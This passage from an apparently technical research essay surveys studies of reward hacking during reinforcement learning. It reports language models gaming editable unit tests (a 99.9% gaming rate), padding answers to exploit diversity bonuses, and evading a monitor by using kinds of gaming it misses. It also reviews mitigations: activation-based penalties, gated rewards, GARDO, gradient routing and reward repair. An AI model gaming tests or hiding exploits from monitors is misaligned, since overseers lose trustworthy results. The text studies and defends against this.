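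GRPO's arithmetic helps explain these results. A correct program and a successfully gamed test both earn a reward of 3.5, but gaming succeeds far more often. A model that solves 10% of its problems, and whose programs always compile, averages only 0.8 from honest attempts. In a group of 16 answers, the size Wu and Tang used, a single gamed answer gets an advantage of 2.65 if the others are one correct program and 14 failures, but only 0.48 if they are 12 correct programs and 3 failures.

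Easier problems therefore weaken the push towards gaming without reversing it. Phi-4-mini might still have started gaming in a longer run.

The cap experiment is more informative about diversity. The model still produced correct programs above the cap, but they no longer counted. Honest solving lasted while it earned enough reward, and being sampled did not by itself protect it. During the honest phase, gaming was the declining alternative, so a method that protects declining alternatives might well have preserved gaming too.

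Wu and Tang's own remedy changes the reward. They wrote pairs of sentences that differ in whether someone takes an illegitimate shortcut, and used the average difference in the network's internal activity as a "shortcut" direction. Scores along this direction ranked a gamed answer above another answer about 97% of the time. In the more successful version, an answer whose score is z standard deviations above its group's average, with z above zero, receives

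r′ = r · (1 − 2 / (1 + e^(−z)))

At z = 1, a reward of 3.5 becomes −1.6, so gaming is no longer rewarded. With this change from the start, Phi-4-mini had a gaming rate of 24.9% instead of 99.9%. It solved 12.0% of the LeetCode problems, not far below the 15.2% it reached with protected tests.

### Models also game the diversity reward

A bonus for being different is one more score that a model can exploit. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, represent each answer as a vector of length 1 that encodes its meaning. They then reward a group of answers according to the volume that its vectors span. For two answers with similarity s, the squared volume is

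1 − s²

This is zero when the answers have identical vectors and 1 when they are unrelated. On mathematics problems with a reward for the right final answer, the model learned to answer correctly and then add irrelevant text. The correct answer earned the reward for correctness, and the irrelevant text made the response look different from the others.

Chen and colleagues replaced the correctness check with a learned reward model that scores the whole response. On a single attempt, the resulting model was about as accurate as one trained with GRPO (76.3% against 76.8%), and it did better with ten attempts (91.2% against 87.9%). They acknowledge that needing a reward model limits the method, since many reasoning tasks have only a check on the final answer. A policy can also exploit a reward model's weaknesses.

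Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, keep the correctness check and use it as a gate. Their method, DIVER, measures how much an answer's wording or equations differ from those of the other answers in its group. The reward is

r′ = r + λ · diversity · [1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0]

They cap the diversity bonus and gradually reduce λ during training. When they gave the bonus to all answers, or only to wrong ones, responses became extremely long and test accuracy dropped sharply. A length penalty stopped responses from growing, but accuracy stayed poor. Giving the bonus only to correct answers avoided both problems.

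Hu and colleagues also offer a theorem that the ungated bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. This can't be true in general, because the total bonus for a finished answer is its diversity score, discounted for length, which varies between answers. The bonus therefore breaks ties between correct answers. With a large enough λ, it could also let an unusual wrong answer beat an ordinary correct one, so the protection against this comes from the gate rather than the theorem.

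However, a gate can exclude gamed answers only if its check detects them. In Wu and Tang's experiment, a gate based on the editable tests would have accepted every successfully gamed answer and then given extra reward for gaming in different ways. The quality threshold in *Forty Shades of Blue* has the same limitation, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's gamed result would have passed such a gate with a perfect score.

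### Which part of GARDO reduces gaming

An image generator can do better on a narrow test while its pictures look worse. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two narrow rewards. One measures how accurately a picture reproduces requested text, and the other, GenEval, checks for the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Ordinary GRPO raised both scores but produced noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds.

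GARDO changes the training in three ways:

- It applies the KL penalty only to the most suspicious images, about 10% of the total. An image is suspicious if it beats much of its batch on the training reward but not on two other reward models.
- It regularly replaces the reference model with the current policy, so that the penalty does not hold back later progress.
- It multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from the most similar image in its group. Images with negative advantages gain nothing from being unusual.

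The table includes HPSv3, a learned predictor of human preferences that was not used in training. The run with an ordinary KL penalty also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a change that on its own raised the HPSv3 score by only about 0.2.

| Training | GenEval score | HPSv3 after GenEval training | Text score | HPSv3 after text training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 0.58 | 9.70 |
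| GRPO | 0.95 | 6.73 | 0.93 | 8.11 |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 0.86 | 9.89 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 0.91 | 9.22 |
| Full GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 0.92 | 9.75 |

The two changes to the KL penalty account for 1.88 of the 2.54 points that GARDO recovers after GenEval training, and 1.11 of the 1.64 points after text training. The diversity term adds the rest and has a larger effect on variety. After GenEval training, the diversity score was 15.6 with GRPO, 20.0 with the changed penalty and 25.0 with the changed penalty and the diversity term.

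The ordinary KL penalty preserved quality best but lowered the training score. GARDO kept that score high while reducing the loss of quality. He et al. also report gains on other measures, but two of these, Aesthetic and ImageReward, are the reward models that GARDO uses to identify suspicious images, so they are less independent than HPSv3.

He and colleagues tested the diversity term by itself only on a toy problem, where it helped a small model find several high-reward regions. That problem has no gap between the reward and the real goal, so we can learn little from it about reward gaming. It makes sense that the penalty matters more than the diversity term, because the two extra reward models provide information about where the training reward is wrong, and the distance between two images does not.

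### Confining gaming to parameters that designers can remove

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, leave the faulty reward alone and control where in the network the model learns to exploit it. They add two sets of new neurons to a language model, called the *retain* and *forget* adapters, and freeze the rest:

1. The model answers with both adapters switched on, and a monitor flags any gaming it recognises.
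2. Flagged answers update only the forget adapter. All other answers update both.
3. After training, the designers remove the forget adapter.

The monitor never affects the reward, so the model earns no extra reward by hiding its gaming. Ward and colleagues also train the model with the forget adapter switched off, on tasks that do not reward gaming, so that it keeps working without the adapter.

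In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles written as code and could game the checks in three ways, only one of which the monitor detected. Penalising flagged answers eliminated that kind of gaming, but the model then used another kind in about 26% of its answers. With gradient routing, the model gamed the checks in up to 38% of answers while both adapters were on. Removing the forget adapter reduced this to 1.6%, below the 4.7% before reinforcement learning. On a version of the task that could not be gamed, the model without this adapter solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training.

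So the intended behaviour improved while gaming was common, and it was available as soon as the designers removed the adapter. This depended on the routing, because when every answer updated both adapters, the model still gamed in about 22% of its answers after the designers removed one.

The two kinds of gaming that the monitor did not detect never spread in this experiment. Ward and colleagues suggest that the kind it detected already earned full reward, so the model had little to gain from finding others. If so, one dominant proxy prevented others from spreading, which benefited the designers. A bonus for variety could have undone this by rewarding the kinds that the monitor did not detect.

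Diversity would have been more useful in a sorting task where gradient routing failed. The model could not tell which prompts allowed gaming, so it gamed on all of them. None of its answers showed the intended behaviour, so the retain adapter had nothing to learn from. When Ward and colleagues changed the arithmetic task so that half the prompts could not be gamed, every method they compared produced about the same skill at honest solving. Those prompts gave honest work a steady source of reward, as the easier problems did in Wu and Tang's study.

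Removing an adapter can also remove useful skills, because unflagged answers train both adapters. In six toy tasks with a much smaller model, Ward and colleagues left out the extra training done with the forget adapter switched off. Performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of the six, although leaving out this training made no significant difference to Qwen3-8B.

### Repairing the reward

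Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, correct the reward itself. Their method learns a correction g and adds it to the designers' original reward:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Show an evaluator pairs of runs, one from that policy and one from a fixed reference policy, and ask which is better.
3. Fit g so that the corrected reward agrees with these judgments.
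4. Repeat with the corrected reward.

In a simulated traffic task, the original reward was the average speed of all vehicles. The self-driving cars learned to block an on-ramp, which kept motorway traffic fast by stopping other vehicles from joining. An evaluator who cares about journey times would prefer the reference policy's ordinary driving. The reward could be corrected to match that preference by raising it for ordinary driving or lowering it for blocking the ramp. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed their training loss to favour lowering the reward, because most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that are too high for some unwanted behaviour. With a standard loss, the corrected reward was too high for poor actions that the reference policy had taken, and results were worse and less stable.

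They tested the method on traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and a small grid world, with judgments simulated from the true reward. In all four, the final policy outperformed the reference policy, and the method matched or beat the alternatives they tried. They also prove that once the policy stops changing, it does at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free judgments, and the guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor.

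The reference policy is a single preserved alternative that gives the evaluator something to compare with the proxy. A competing method that compared only runs from the current policy often failed to find what needed correcting. The repair still worked with a randomly initialised reference policy, so the alternative did not have to be good.

After gradient routing, the network already contains the intended behaviour. After reward repair, the intended behaviour earns more reward than the proxy, but the policy still has to learn it through further training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that the repaired reward could reliably train new policies from different random seeds. In the insulin task, however, performance eventually deteriorated with longer training on the repaired reward, which suggests that the policy had found another fault in it.

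### Recovery after a correction

Preserving alternatives could save a lot of training once the reward is corrected. Suppose gamed answers now earn 0 and intended ones 1. In the softmax model with only these two behaviours, an intended behaviour that still has a 1% share reaches 50% after about 54 units of time, while one at 0.01% needs about 5,000. With GRPO, a group in which every answer is gamed still produces no update, and such groups are more common the rarer the intended behaviour has become. Scoring gamed answers below honest failures would also help, since training could then move the policy away from gaming before the policy found a correct answer.

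None of the experiments described here tests this prediction by letting a proxy take over, correcting the reward, and comparing recovery with and without preserved alternatives. The closest experiment trained new policies on a repaired reward, but those policies had never learned the proxy. Wu and Tang also did not correct the reward after gaming took over, so the fairly high HumanEval scores are only indirect evidence that honest solving would return quickly.

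Their programming task would suit such an experiment. Once the model was mostly gaming the tests, an experimenter could protect them and continue training from that model in two separate runs, one with replay of honest solutions saved from the middle phase and one without. A third run could start from a checkpoint saved during that phase, and a fourth from the original model. Counting the answers each run needs to reach the same honest success rate would show how much replay reduces the training required, and whether retraining the gaming model takes less than starting from an earlier one.
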